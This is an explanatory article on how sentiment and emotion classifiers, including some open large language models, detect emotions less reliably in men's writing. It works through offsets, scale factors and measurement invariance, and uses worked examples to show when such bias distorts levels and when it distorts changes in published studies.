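salience error = neutral labels / (neutral labels + correct labels)

Suppose a tool labels 60 of 100 sad posts negative, 10 positive and 30 neutral. The valence error is 10/70, or 14%, and the salience error is 30/90, or 33%. The detection rate, which is the share of posts the tool labels correctly, is 60%.

Valence errors were more common for men in nearly every comparison:

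| Level of analysis | Comparisons | Significantly more valence errors for men | Required p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative sentiment | 18 | 18 | below 0.001 |
| Five emotions | 45 | 43 | below 0.0002 |
| Sixteen mood tags | 144 | 115 | below 0.00006 |

Women's error rates were not significantly higher in any comparison. The gap between women and men was wider for salience errors, so the tools were especially likely to label men's emotional posts as neutral. This fits the idea that men write less explicitly. The NRC lexicon may be an exception, since its salience error for negative posts appeared higher for women, but the difference did not meet the preregistered threshold.

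These counts show that the pattern is consistent, but they are a poor guide to its size, because even small differences are significant in a sample this large. For example, if a tool made errors on 20.0% of 100,000 posts by women, an error rate of 20.6% on 100,000 posts by men would pass the first threshold. The result for sentiment is also weaker evidence than 18 separate studies would be, because all nine tools scored the same posts and the significance test treats each post as independent, even though the average person wrote about 12 of them.

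The gap also varied by mood. Measured by the study's bias attribution factor, which the next section explains, it was widest for "excited", "furious" and "lonely" and narrowest for "angry", "frustrated" and "annoyed".

The researchers then asked nine large language models to label each post negative, neutral or positive. All nine made more valence errors and more salience errors on men's posts. The researchers call this part exploratory because they had not preregistered it. To protect the users' privacy, they ran the models on their own computers, which limited them to open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Larger commercial models might have a smaller gap if they are better at inferring feelings from context, but no model can reliably detect a feeling that the author has left out of the post.

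### What a mood tag can and cannot establish

The study treats the mood tag as the correct label, which is sensible if the aim is to find out how people feel, because only the author has direct access to the feeling. But the text may be about something other than the author's mood. Someone who tags a post "sad" and writes "Anyone up for a chat?" has expressed little sadness in words. A tool that labels the post neutral has described the text correctly but missed the author's mood.

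If men write more posts of this kind, the higher error rate for men is partly due to their posts rather than to a fault in the tools. Men's scores could then match the wording of their posts without matching how they felt.

Women and men may also use the tags differently. If women chose "furious" only for intense anger, while some men also chose it for mild complaints, the tools would seem to miss more fury in men's posts even if they measured the strength of feeling equally well for both. Li and colleagues also found many posts with clear emotional wording that their writers had labelled "neutral", and they note that outsiders cannot check such labels.

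All the TalkLife posts in the analysis had an emotional tag. The study therefore measures how often tools miss an emotion but cannot measure how often they find one in an unemotional post. Suppose a tool detects 80% of women's sad posts and 70% of men's, but also labels 20% of women's unemotional posts and 10% of men's as sad. It has a higher detection rate for women and a higher false-positive rate as well. On a forum where 40% of posts by each gender are sad and the rest are unemotional, it would report

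women: 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 44%

men: 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 34%

Men's figure is too low, as the TalkLife results would suggest, but women's is too high, which those results could not have revealed.

People go to TalkLife to talk about their feelings, so the men who use it may be more open than men on a football forum or in a company chat. If so, tools could miss even more in men's writing elsewhere. They could also miss less, since hotel reviews produced only a small gap. The TalkLife study and Thelwall's studies used English texts and compared only women and men. TalkLife lets users choose "nonbinary" or enter their own description, but these groups wrote too few posts for a statistical analysis.

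### Do people make the same errors?

Human annotators might cause the problem, since many classifiers learn from their labels. The researchers tested this with the 1,001 descriptions of emotional events mentioned earlier. Annotators' error rates were 27.8% for men's texts and 23.6% for women's.

Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019) collected these texts from people in the UK and Ireland for *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English*. They gave each writer one of seven emotions and a sentence to complete, such as "I felt joy when". Men wrote 423 of the texts and women wrote 578.

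The two error rates are based on 5,005 answers, one from each of five annotators for each text, and the difference between them is significant (p = 0.001) if those answers are treated as independent. But answers about the same text are related, because a vague description is likely to mislead all five annotators. Using the majority answer for each text avoids this problem and gives error rates of 23.4% for men and 18.2% for women. This difference is only just significant (p = 0.047), with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 10 percentage points.

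The mix of emotions does not explain the higher error rate on men's texts. Shame was the hardest emotion to recognize and joy the easiest, but shame made up a smaller share of men's texts (13.5%) than of women's (14.9%). If each emotion had been equally hard to recognize in both groups, the mix would have made the error rate about one percentage point lower on men's texts than on women's.

The annotators' gender may contribute to differences in accuracy between texts written by women and by men. In the study by Li and colleagues, annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race detected 39% of the emotions on average, compared with 35% for annotators who differed in at least two of these. A mostly female group of annotators might therefore do worse on men's texts. But the study had too few posts from each group to separate the effect of gender from the effects of age and race.

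It is also unclear how much the annotators' errors matter for valence. Six of the seven emotions in the event descriptions are negative, and many errors confused one negative emotion with another. For example, annotators mistook shame for guilt in 35% of cases and disgust for anger in 25%. For each of the 143 joyful texts, at least four of the five annotators recognized the joy. People can evidently misidentify an emotion and still get its valence right. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) reports a similar finding. Readers in that study were generally poor at working out how people who wrote social media posts had judged an event, but they did better on some questions, including how pleasant the event had been.

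Differences in what women and men write are the simplest explanation for why VADER, the NRC lexicon and Thelwall's classifiers were all less accurate for men. Annotators' errors can't be the main cause in every tool. VADER and the NRC lexicon rely on ratings of separate words, so nobody had to judge a man's or a woman's text to build their word lists. Thelwall's classifiers learned from the reviewers' own ratings rather than annotators' labels. Poor labels may still add to the gap in some classifiers.

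### Why a higher average does not prove bias

Some researchers look for gender bias without an independent record of what people felt. In *Investigating gender and racial-ethnic biases in sentiment analysis of language*, Zhou and Srivastava (2024) applied common tools, including AFINN and the NRC lexicon, to interviews with participants in a multi-day simulated team competition. Women's scores were higher on average and varied more than men's. Zhou and Srivastava describe this as a measurement bias by gender.

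A higher average score for women does not by itself show that a tool is biased. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* defines a tool as biased if it gives two groups different scores even though their true levels are the same, or if its accuracy differs between them. The women in the competition may have expressed more emotion than the men. Women's higher ratings in online reviews are a useful comparison because reviewers choose those ratings themselves, without a sentiment tool.

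An invented example shows how an unbiased tool can produce such a gap. Suppose it gives an average score of 0.7 to five-star reviews and 0.2 to three-star reviews, whoever wrote them. If 60% of the women's reviews and 40% of the men's have five stars, and the rest have three, the averages are

women: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50

men: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

Comparing reviews with the same star rating eliminates the gap. The interviews had no equivalent rating, so Zhou and Srivastava could not make this comparison.

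The greater variation in women's scores is ambiguous for the same reason. If women put more of their feelings into words, a tool will detect more of the changes in how they feel, and its scale factor will be larger for women. But women's scores would also vary more if the competition affected them more strongly.

Zhou and Srivastava also tested for predictive bias, which would mean that the same sentiment score predicts a different outcome for women and men. Researchers usually test for this by fitting a line for each group:

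predicted outcome = a + b × sentiment score

If a or b differs between the groups, the score has predictive bias. The study found no such bias by gender, which is some evidence against a constant error in women's favor. If a tool added 0.2 to every woman's score, a woman with a score of 0.5 would be comparable to a man with 0.3, and predictions based on men's scores would be wrong for her by b × 0.2. But the test can detect such an error only if sentiment predicts the outcome reasonably well. If b were 0.1, the prediction would be off by only 0.02, which is easy to miss in a study of interviews.

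## When bias distorts baseline levels and when it leaves changes intact

If a sentiment tool adds a constant amount to women's scores, it distorts the baseline gap between women and men but not the change in women's average from one year to the next. Changes are therefore more trustworthy than levels when the error is constant. However, a tool's error can depend on how emotional a text is, whom it mentions and who wrote it.

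### Offsets and scale factors

A simple model separates two kinds of error. For each group,

measured valence = offset + scale factor × true valence

The offset is a constant amount that the tool adds to the group's scores. The scale factor is how many points the measured score moves when true valence moves by one point. A perfect tool has an offset of 0 and a scale factor of 1 for everyone.

If women and men have the same scale factor, subtracting men's measured valence from women's gives

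baseline gap = (women's offset − men's offset) + scale factor × true gap

so any difference between the offsets goes straight into the gap. In a within-group change, the same offset appears twice and cancels:

(offset + scale factor × later valence) − (offset + scale factor × earlier valence) = scale factor × true change

Suppose a tool adds 0.03 to women's scores and otherwise works perfectly. Women's true valence is 0.02 higher than men's, and both groups' valence falls by 0.10 between January and June.

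| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True valence in January | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Measured valence in January | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| True valence in June | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Measured valence in June | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The measured gap is two and a half times the true gap in both months, but the measured fall is correct for each group. If the tool added the 0.03 to men's scores instead, men would wrongly seem 0.01 more positive than women. An offset of 0.03 is large compared with the average gaps in the 2018 template test, but even an offset of 0.01 would inflate the gap in this example by half.

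Unequal scale factors cause a different error. If the tool misses some of what men express, men's scale factor might be 0.8 while women's is 1. The tool then measures a true fall of 0.10 in both groups as 0.10 for women and 0.08 for men, and an analyst might conclude that the events of that spring upset women more. Following the same people over time does not remove this error, because the scale factor multiplies every change.

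Unequal scale factors also affect the baseline gap, by an amount that depends on how positive the texts are. In this example, women and men feel the same at all times, and zero is neutral:

| True valence of both groups | Measured, women | Measured, men | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Women seem happier than men in good times and unhappier in bad times, because the tool pulls men's scores towards neutral.

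If the offset and the positive scale factor stay constant, whatever their size, the direction of a group's change and the date when its average peaked will be correct. Correlations over time will also be correct, because a correlation does not depend on the level or unit of a series.

This may help explain why emotion on social media tracks a country's mood over time better than it ranks regions. Earlier research had found only weak correlations between regional averages of social media emotion and well-being. *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) compared 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly survey of about 2,000 people. The share of tweets with LIWC sadness words correlated at 0.69 with the share of respondents who felt sad. The correlation was 0.67 in a later period, for which the researchers had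 registered their prediction in advance.

Positive words did much worse, correlating at only 0.30 and 0.04 with the share of happy respondents. A constant offset does not distort such a comparison, but the tool's scores still have to change with the feeling. A high correlation also does not show that the scale factors for women and men are equal. A tool that records only 80% of every rise in men's sadness has the same correlation as one that records all of it.

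### Changes in points and in percent

Whether a bias distorts a change also depends on how the analyst reports it. Suppose the share of a group's posts that are joyful rises from 20% to 30%:

| Error in the tool | Measured before | Measured after | Change in points | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 10 | 50% |
| Offset of 5 points | 25% | 35% | 10 | 40% |
| Scale factor of 0.8 | 16% | 24% | 8 | 50% |
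| Both | 21% | 29% | 8 | 38% |

A pure offset leaves the change in points correct but distorts the percentage change, because the analyst divides by an inflated starting value. A pure scale error shrinks the change and the starting value by the same proportion, so only the percentage change stays correct. Percentages make little sense for average valence on a scale from −1 to 1, where a trivial rise from 0.01 to 0.03 would be a 200% increase.

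*Gender in the disclosure of loneliness on Twitter during COVID-19 lockdowns* provides a real case. It counts the users who disclosed loneliness each day, averaged over the week before and the week after March 15, 2020:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Week before | 1,062 | 937 |
| Week after | 1,950 | 1,537 |
| Increase in users | 888 | 600 |
| Increase in percent | 84% | 64% |

Women's increase was larger in both number of users and percentage. If the method found lonely men only about two thirds as often as lonely women (600 / 888 = 0.68), that could explain the difference in users, but it would not affect the percentages. For the percentages to match, 219 of the men counted each day would have to be false alarms, so that the true number rose from 718 to 1,318. Someone who attributes both differences to the method therefore has to assume either that it had both a much lower detection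 rate and many more false alarms for men, or that its error changed in March.

*Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) uses similar reasoning to compare people who report having ADHD with people who report being autistic. For each symptom that differed, the researchers reduced the higher group's scores in steps of one percentage point, up to 50%, until the difference disappeared or reversed. The required reduction shows how much the tool would have to over-score one group to produce the difference by itself.

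### Shares of posts

When a tool labels posts instead of scoring them, its offset and scale factor follow from its error rates. Suppose a share p of a group's posts express sadness. The tool labels a proportion d of these as sad (its detection rate) and a proportion f of all the other posts as sad (its false-positive rate). The measured share is then

d × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (d − f) × p

So the offset is the false-positive rate, and the scale factor is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate.

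With a false-positive rate of 10% for both groups and detection rates of 80% for women and 70% for men, the scale factors are 0.7 and 0.6. If the true share rises from 20% to 40% in both groups, the tool reports

women: from 24% to 38%, up 14 points or 58%

men: from 22% to 34%, up 12 points or 55%

The true rise was 20 points, or 100%. The lower detection rate shrinks men's change in points, and the false positives distort both percentages.

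Changes in women's and men's scores can be comparable even if the detection rates differ. The tool in an earlier example had detection rates of 80% for women and 70% for men, and false-positive rates of 20% and 10%. It classified 44% of women's posts and 34% of men's as sad when the true share was 40% in both groups. Its scale factor, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, is 0.6 for both groups. If the true share rose to 50% in both, the tool would classify 50% of women's posts and 40% of men's as sad. The false gap of 10 points would remain, but the measured increase would be 6 points in each group, correctly showing that both had changed by the same amount.

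The TalkLife results therefore do not prove that tools understate men's changes. They show lower detection rates for men, but the false-positive rates are unknown. If men's false-positive rate is lower by at least as much as their detection rate, their changes will not look too small relative to women's.

False positives matter most for rare emotions. In *Measuring daily-life fear perception change*, Chai, Palacios and colleagues (2022) used a BERT classifier to find expressions of fear in 16 million posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. In 2019 it labelled an average of 2.45% of each day's posts as fearful. If it had wrongly labelled just 1% of the posts that weren't fearful, these errors would have made up 40% of the posts labelled fearful. If it had also detected 84% of the fearful posts, as it did on everyday topics, a doubling of the true share of fearful posts would have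 raised the measured share by only about 60%.

### The bias attribution factor

*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* proposes a measure of the false difference that unequal detection can create. It takes two groups that express an emotion equally often, one all women and the other all men. If e is the tool's error rate for women's emotional posts and e + Δ is its error rate for men's, then

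bias attribution factor = (1 − e) / (1 − (e + Δ)) − 1

Suppose women and men express an emotion in the same share of their posts, but a tool misses 20% of those posts by women and 30% of those by men. It then detects 80% and 70% of them. The true share cancels in the ratio of the two measured rates, so an analyst would report that women express the emotion 0.8 / 0.7 − 1 ≈ 14% more often than men.

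The factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of tool and mood tag on TalkLife, with a maximum of about 50%. Averaged over the tools, it was 23.7% for "excited", 9.7% for "happy", 8.6% for "sad" and 3.8% for "annoyed". The unweighted average is about 14% for the five positive tags and 10% for the eleven negative ones. If that pattern held elsewhere, tools would miss somewhat more of men's positive feeling than of their negative feeling, which would make women's valence look more positive relative to men's.

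The factor doesn't account for false positives, which can make the false difference smaller. With the same detection rates as before and a false-positive rate of 5% for both groups, if 30% of posts express the emotion, the tool reports 27.5% for women and 24.5% for men, a relative difference of 12%. If only 5% of posts express it, the relative difference is 6%. A higher false-positive rate for women would make the difference larger.

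For scale, the researchers list changes that earlier work found on social media: a 20% rise in anxiety after the election of a prime minister in Spain, a 40% rise in sadness in the US after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and an 80% rise in anger in Germany after the Hanau shootings. The bias attribution factor compares women with men, whereas these figures compare a country's users before and after an event. Unequal detection can create a false change of this kind only if the mix of women and men changes.

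### A changing mix of women and men

If women and men express an emotion equally often and the tool has no false positives, the measured share for a whole forum is

true share × (women's share of posts × women's detection rate + men's share of posts × men's detection rate)

Suppose 30% of posts are emotional and the detection rates are again 80% for women and 70% for men. If women's share of the posts rises from 40% to 60%, the measured share changes from

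0.30 × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 22.2%

to

0.30 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 22.8%

This is an increase of 2.7%, although nobody's feelings have changed.

A fairly large shift in the mix of male and female authors therefore has a modest effect. For posts tagged "anxious", the average bias attribution factor is 12.4%. A complete switch from male to female authors would raise measured anxiety by only 12.4%, and a shift from 40% to 60% women would raise it by about 2.4%. Some tools are more biased than average, but a changing mix is unlikely to explain the 20% rise in Spain. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* warns that changes in women's and men's activity could account for published findings. This is a concern for changes of a few percent and for comparisons between groups with very different gender mixes, such as a nursing forum and an engineering forum.

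A change in the mix of women and men can mislead even if the tool is perfect. If 35% of women's posts and 25% of men's really are emotional, the same shift in the mix raises the forum's share of emotional posts from 29% to 31%, a relative increase of 7%. This is more than twice the effect of the unequal detection rates.

Analysts can avoid both problems by holding the gender mix constant. In the British data, men wrote 63.9% of the tweets by users whose gender was known, so Garcia and colleagues calculated the share of emotional tweets separately for women and men and averaged the two. In the example with unequal detection, this gives (24% + 21%) / 2 = 22.5% at both dates. When the researchers tracked 12 emotions through explicit statements such as "I am sad", the correlations with the survey were similar without this adjustment, so the changing mix probably had little effect on them.

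Chai and colleagues followed a fixed set of 536,000 users, which keeps newcomers from changing the sample. But if the women in that set start posting more often, women's share of the posts still goes up. To remove that effect, an analyst has to average each person's posts before averaging over people, or analyze women and men separately.

### Offsets that do not stay constant

Many tools squeeze their scores into a limited range, and this turns an offset into a scale error. Suppose gender bias adds 1 to the sum x in VADER's formula, x / √(x² + 15), for women's texts:

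| Change in the unbiased sum | Change in VADER's score without the offset | Change in VADER's score with the offset |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 4 | 0 to 0.72 (+0.72) | 0.25 to 0.79 (+0.54) |
| From 0 to −4 | 0 to −0.72 (−0.72) | 0.25 to −0.61 (−0.86) |

The offset makes improvements in women's mood look a quarter smaller than they were, and declines a fifth larger. An offset of 1 is large, about half the score of the word "good". With an offset of 0.2, the measured rise would be 0.68 instead of 0.72. Classifiers that output probabilities have the same problem.

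The offset can also change when people start writing about different things. Bias by person mentioned affects only the texts that mention someone, so a group's offset depends on how many of its texts do. Suppose a tool adds 0.03 to posts about women, and a woman runs for president. If the share of men's posts that are about a woman rises from 20% to 50%, men's average rises by 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.009 with no change in mood. With the 0.077 that the BiLSTM classifier added in the job-title test, it would rise by 0.023. The effect could be larger in complex sentences, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out can contain several gendered words.

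Ordinary mood swings change how often people mention others, but this hardly affects measured valence. Garcia and colleagues found that tweets with sadness words were 75% more likely than other tweets to refer to a third person. If 20% of the other tweets do so, then 35% of the sad ones do. If sad tweets rise from 10% to 20% of the total, the share of all tweets that refer to a third person rises from 21.5% to 23%. Even if all the additional references were to women, an offset of 0.03 would shift the average by less than 0.0005. Sudden changes of subject are more likely to distort the average.

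A new topic can also change the detection rate. The Weibo classifier detected 84% of fearful test posts on everyday topics but only 74% of those about COVID-19. If half of all fearful posts switched to COVID-19, the average detection rate would fall to 79%, and a real increase of 10% would be measured as 3% (1.10 × 0.79 / 0.84 = 1.03). If women switched topics more than men did, women's increase would be underestimated relative to men's. Chai and colleagues reduced this problem by focusing on posts without COVID-19 words.

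Classifier bias is less likely to explain large changes. On January 23, 2020, the day the authorities announced Wuhan's lockdown, the classifier labeled 9.1% of posts as fearful, almost four times the average for 2019. Detecting every fearful post instead of 84% of them could have increased the measured share by only 19%. If real fear had not risen, the classifier would have had to mislabel more than 6% of all posts that day, on top of its usual errors, to produce the peak. The researchers had included posts about COVID-19 in the training data so that a word such as "virus" alone would not cause a post to be mislabeled.

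### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face the same problem when they compare groups' scores on a questionnaire. They speak of measurement invariance when a test measures the same thing in the same way in every group. *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021) cites a definition from 1989 by the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh, which amounts to

probability of a score, given the true level and the group = probability of that score, given the true level alone

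In other words, two equally happy people should have the same chance of any given score, whatever their gender.

In the usual statistical model, each question has a loading, which corresponds to the scale factor, and an intercept, which corresponds to the offset. Psychologists distinguish degrees of invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper about giving human psychological tests to AI systems, describes metric invariance, in which the loadings are equal but the intercepts may differ. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts too. Applied to sentiment tools, this gives the following conditions:

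| Question | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Did women's valence rise or fall? | Women's offset and scale factor stay the same over time |
| Did women's valence change by more points than men's? | The same for both groups, and their scale factors are equal |
| Did the share of joyful posts grow by a larger percentage among women? | Neither group has an offset, and each group's scale factor stays the same over time |
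| Is women's valence higher than men's? | Both the offsets and the scale factors are equal |

Stability over time is hard to establish for text. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) explains that language evolves and that newer models represent the same word differently depending on its context. Its method uses fixed embeddings and fixed reference words to keep the scale steady, but the researchers do not regard this as a full test of invariance. A lexicon's scores also stay fixed while people's use of the words changes. If young men start using "sick" as praise before other people do, the lexicon's error for men changes.

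Ikram and Haig (2026), in *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?*, simulated how much unequal measurement can distort results. They compared platforms such as Reddit and YouTube, but the problem has the same structure as comparing women and men. In the simulation, true sentiment was identical on every platform and dropped after a political event. Each platform had its own bias and its own cut-offs for labelling posts negative, neutral or positive. Ikram and Haig ran the simulation 500 times, averaging the labels over all platforms, as many studies do.

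The measured average had the wrong sign on 13.8 of 60 days, so the public seemed content when it was unhappy or the reverse. The drop after the event was measured much more accurately. The true drop from the ten days before to the ten days after was 0.332, and the measured drop was about an eighth too large. When all the platforms had the same unbiased measurement, the wrong signs almost disappeared, but most of the error in the drop remained because it came from reducing sentiment to three labels.

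The simulation supports the view that changes are more robust than levels, but its exact numbers depend on settings that Ikram and Haig did not fit to real data. The sign was wrong on 4.5 days when the platforms' differences were half as large, and on 42.9 days when they were one and a half times as large. It was never wrong when true sentiment started slightly below zero instead of slightly above it. The simulation also kept the platforms' biases constant throughout, a condition that real tools may not meet.

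Psychologists can test a questionnaire for invariance because it has many questions, so they can check whether one works differently from the rest. A single valence score doesn't allow this comparison. Ikram and Haig plan to test real posts with several indicators, including the eight emotions in the NRC lexicon.

### Studies that rely on the argument

No published study appears to defend its results by explicitly arguing that gender bias affects levels but not changes. Many studies do not address classification errors. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed research that used trained text classifiers and found only one article that reported correcting for their errors. *Expressions of Sentiments During Code Reviews* (2018), which compares female and male programmers, does state its assumption that the sentiment tool's errors did not depend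 on the author's gender. The researchers had no reason to doubt this, but they had no evidence for it either.

Some studies rely on the argument implicitly through their statistics. *Emotional Distress During COVID-19 by Mental Health Conditions and Economic Vulnerability* estimates weekly changes in the distress that people express in their tweets. Leaving out seasonal terms, its model is

distress score = constant for the person + effect of the week + random error

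The constant, known as a fixed effect, absorbs everything about a person that stays the same, including any offset in the tool. The researchers conclude that they do not need to control for demographic characteristics such as gender. For offsets, they are right. But they also estimate the weekly effects separately by sex, to see whether events affected some groups differently. Subtracting a person's average removes the offset but leaves the scale factor in place:

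score − person's average score = scale factor × (true distress − person's average true distress)

If the scale factor is 1 for women and 0.8 for men, the measured effect of an equally stressful week will be 25% larger for women. Comparing the two groups' effects therefore requires equal scale factors, which fixed effects do not ensure.

*The emotional effect of terrorism*, a study of British tweets, also uses fixed effects to remove all differences between people that do not change over time. Fixed effects don't remove errors that begin with the event. After an attack, people share news containing words such as "killed" and "victims", which have very low valence whatever the person feels. If men share more of this news than women, men will seem more upset, and fixed effects can't correct that because the error did not exist before the attack.

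Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Cinderella Complex*, come closest to applying the argument to gender. They examined whether stories make women's happiness depend on men, using 6,087 movie synopses, 1,109 scripts and 7,226 books. They used word embeddings to give each sentence or paragraph a happiness score, then tracked the scores of those that named a character. Female characters scored higher than male ones overall, but the researchers' claim depends on the increase in women's scores when a man is present. They also standardized the scores within each character, which removes a constant offset.

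This result holds up fairly well. If the method scored words for women as happier, adding a man to a woman's scene should dilute those words and lower the score, but the score went up. Subject matter is a more likely problem, because scenes with both a woman and a man are often about love or weddings, and words for these things may score as happy even when the woman is unhappy.

Xu and colleagues also found that women's happiness rises more steeply than men's during scenes with both, but this is weaker evidence because women's happiness also falls more steeply in those scenes. A larger scale factor for women would produce both patterns, and the method may have introduced one. The researchers kept a running total of each character's scores over the story and rescaled it to range from 0 to 1. If scores fluctuate at random, the range of this total before rescaling grows with the square root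 of the number of sentences. After rescaling, a character who appears in 25 sentences would therefore have slopes about twice as steep as one who appears in 100 (√(100 / 25) = 2).

Female leads seem to appear less often in the synopses. The network of word pairs found near their names has 921,208 links, compared with 1,319,208 for male leads. Women's steeper curves may therefore partly reflect their smaller roles.

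## Published comparisons of women and men, reread with the bias in mind

Most published comparisons of women and men report a gap in average valence, and an offset in the tool can distort that gap. Some studies also report a trend, or test whether one gap is larger than another, and a constant offset cancels out of both.

### Small gaps in average valence

Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2022), in *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, used the NRC VAD lexicon, on its older scale from 0 to 1, to score about 8.2 million comments from 2018 and 2019 that mentioned a single politician. Comments about women averaged 0.314 and comments about men 0.325. The researchers call this gap of 0.05 standard deviations negligible.

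Hipson and Mohammad (2020), in *PoKi*, used the same lexicon on poems that schoolchildren had submitted to a publisher's website, and inferred the children's gender from their first names. Girls' poems averaged 0.636 and boys' poems 0.613, a gap of 0.21 standard deviations. A randomly chosen girl's poem would score higher than a randomly chosen boy's poem about 56% of the time.

Both claims are about levels, and both gaps are about as large as biases that researchers have measured in other tools. In the 2018 template test, the valence systems that favoured women scored sentences about them higher by roughly 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison is loose because those systems were not plain lexicons and the test measured bias by the gender of the person mentioned, not of the author.

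Reddit comments about women scored lower on valence, and the most likely bias doesn't explain this, because words associated with women score slightly higher in NRC VAD. The researchers also replaced references to each politician with a placeholder, which removed the most obvious gendered words. The bias could still have made the measured gap smaller than the real one. If the remaining words added 0.02 to comments about women, the real gap would be 0.031, almost three times the reported one.

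Missing words may be a bigger problem. The Reddit averages are strangely low for this lexicon, which gave the children's poems about 0.63 and a small sample of poems by adults 0.57. Hipson and Mohammad left out poems with fewer than five listed words. Marjanovic and colleagues apparently kept every comment, since the number of comments in their valence test is almost exactly the total. A comment without any listed words may therefore have counted as a zero. Comments about women were shorter (34 words on average, compared with 40), so they would contain no listed words more often. If the other comments averaged 0.55 for both genders, two extra zeros per hundred comments about women would produce the whole gap:

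0.02 × 0.55 = 0.011

Marjanovic and colleagues also ran a RoBERTa classifier, which does not have this problem. With this tool too, men had higher odds of appearing in a positive comment, 1.17 times women's. If 25% of the comments about women were positive, for example, 28% of those about men would be. Two volunteers also labelled the 200 words most typical of comments about one gender or the other, and negative words were not significantly more common for either. These results fit the researchers' conclusion that there is no large gap in tone, but they don't establish that there is a small one, because pretrained classifiers have often favored men in gender-swap tests and the researchers report no such test of either tool.

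The gap in the children's poems is larger, and Hipson and Mohammad name a notable driver of it, the word "love". It makes up 1.94% of the words in girls' poems and 1.19% in boys'. Its valence is close to 1, about 0.4 above the average of the other listed words. How much this contributes depends on whether the percentages refer to all words or only to those in the lexicon, which are about 28% of the total:

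listed words only: 0.0075 × 0.4 = 0.003

all words: (0.0075 / 0.28) × 0.4 = 0.011

So "love" accounts for between an eighth and almost half of the 0.023 gap. Whether that part is bias depends on how children use the word. If girls write "I love pizza" where boys who like pizza just as much write "pizza is good", the lexicon exaggerates the difference between them.

Gendered nouns can't explain much of the gap. An average poem has about 14 listed words, so to produce a gap of 0.023, every girl's poem would need a noun that scored 0.32 higher than its counterpart in a boy's poem (0.023 × 14). But going by the trend in the Glasgow ratings, the gap would also appear if girls' words were, on average, about a quarter of a point more feminine on the seven-point scale. That difference in vocabulary could reflect happier subjects, or it could come from words that raters like for reasons unrelated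 to the child's mood.

Hipson and Mohammad checked that their conclusions held when they reversed the scores of negated words and when they changed the minimum number of listed words. These checks rule out some calculation errors but not any bias in the word scores. The researchers also describe a lighthearted Halloween poem that contained the words "monster", "ghost", "witch" and "scary" and scored high on fear. If boys wrote more such poems, their average valence would be too low. Hipson and Mohammad sensibly present their results as patterns in the use of emotion words, not as a measure of how children feel.

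### Gaps that vary with the setting

Marjanovic and colleagues also compared the gap across political communities on Reddit, which removes any constant offset.

| Community | NRC VAD, women minus men | Classifier, men's odds of a positive comment relative to women's |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | no significant difference | 0.87 |
| Right-leaning | −0.03 | no significant difference |
| r/the_Donald | −0.01 | 1.34 |

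Results from both tools suggest that women fared worse relative to men on r/the_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, than in left-leaning communities. This is better evidence than the overall gap, particularly because the researchers found similar patterns after removing all comments about Trump. But the results differ for right-leaning communities, where the lexicon showed its largest gap and the classifier showed none. The researchers acknowledge that the communities may also have discussed different politicians.

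Neither tool measures whether a comment supports the politician. Bestvater and Monroe's *Sentiment is Not Stance* distinguishes the overall tone of a political text from its stance towards a particular target. "The press treated her horribly" is negative in tone but sympathetic to the woman. If female politicians attract more comments of this kind, their scores will be lower even though the writers support them.

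*Beyond Neutrality* (Andrich, 2025) used neural classifiers to measure the tone of almost 900,000 news articles about 1,095 US politicians during the 2010s. Among politicians with a moderate amount of coverage, female Democrats received more negative coverage than male Democrats, but female Republicans received less negative coverage than male Republicans. A classifier that scored coverage of all women as more negative by the same amount could produce one of these gaps but not both, so the difference between the parties is more credible than either gap alone.

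An offset that differs by party is still possible. A classifier may have learned to associate certain policies or politicians with negativity because they often appear in angry articles. If female Democrats featured in more stories about one such policy, the classifier might score those stories too low. The study's abstract gives the directions of the gaps but not their sizes, so the gaps can't be compared with measured offsets. Van der Pas and Aaldering reviewed 86 studies in *Gender Differences in Political Media Coverage* and found no overall gender bias in tone. That is compatible with Andrich's result, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

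Jones, Shiramizu and Jones (2024), in *Decoding the language of first impressions*, tested a difference in differences directly. They asked 244 people to describe their first impressions of photographs from a set of 2,222 faces, and a typical answer was two or three words long. For female and male faces separately, an algorithm sorted the words into a positive topic (e.g. "happy" and "friendly") and a negative one (e.g. "serious" and "sad"). The researchers then ran VADER on the 20 most typical words of each topic.

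The words used to describe male faces scored 0.15 lower than those for female faces on VADER's scale from −1 to 1, with a 94% credible interval from −0.31 to 0.01. Tool bias is unlikely to explain this difference. When Ungless and colleagues swapped "woman" and "man" in their test, VADER's scores didn't change. The same people also described faces of both sexes, so any difference in VADER's accuracy between female and male writers would largely cancel out.

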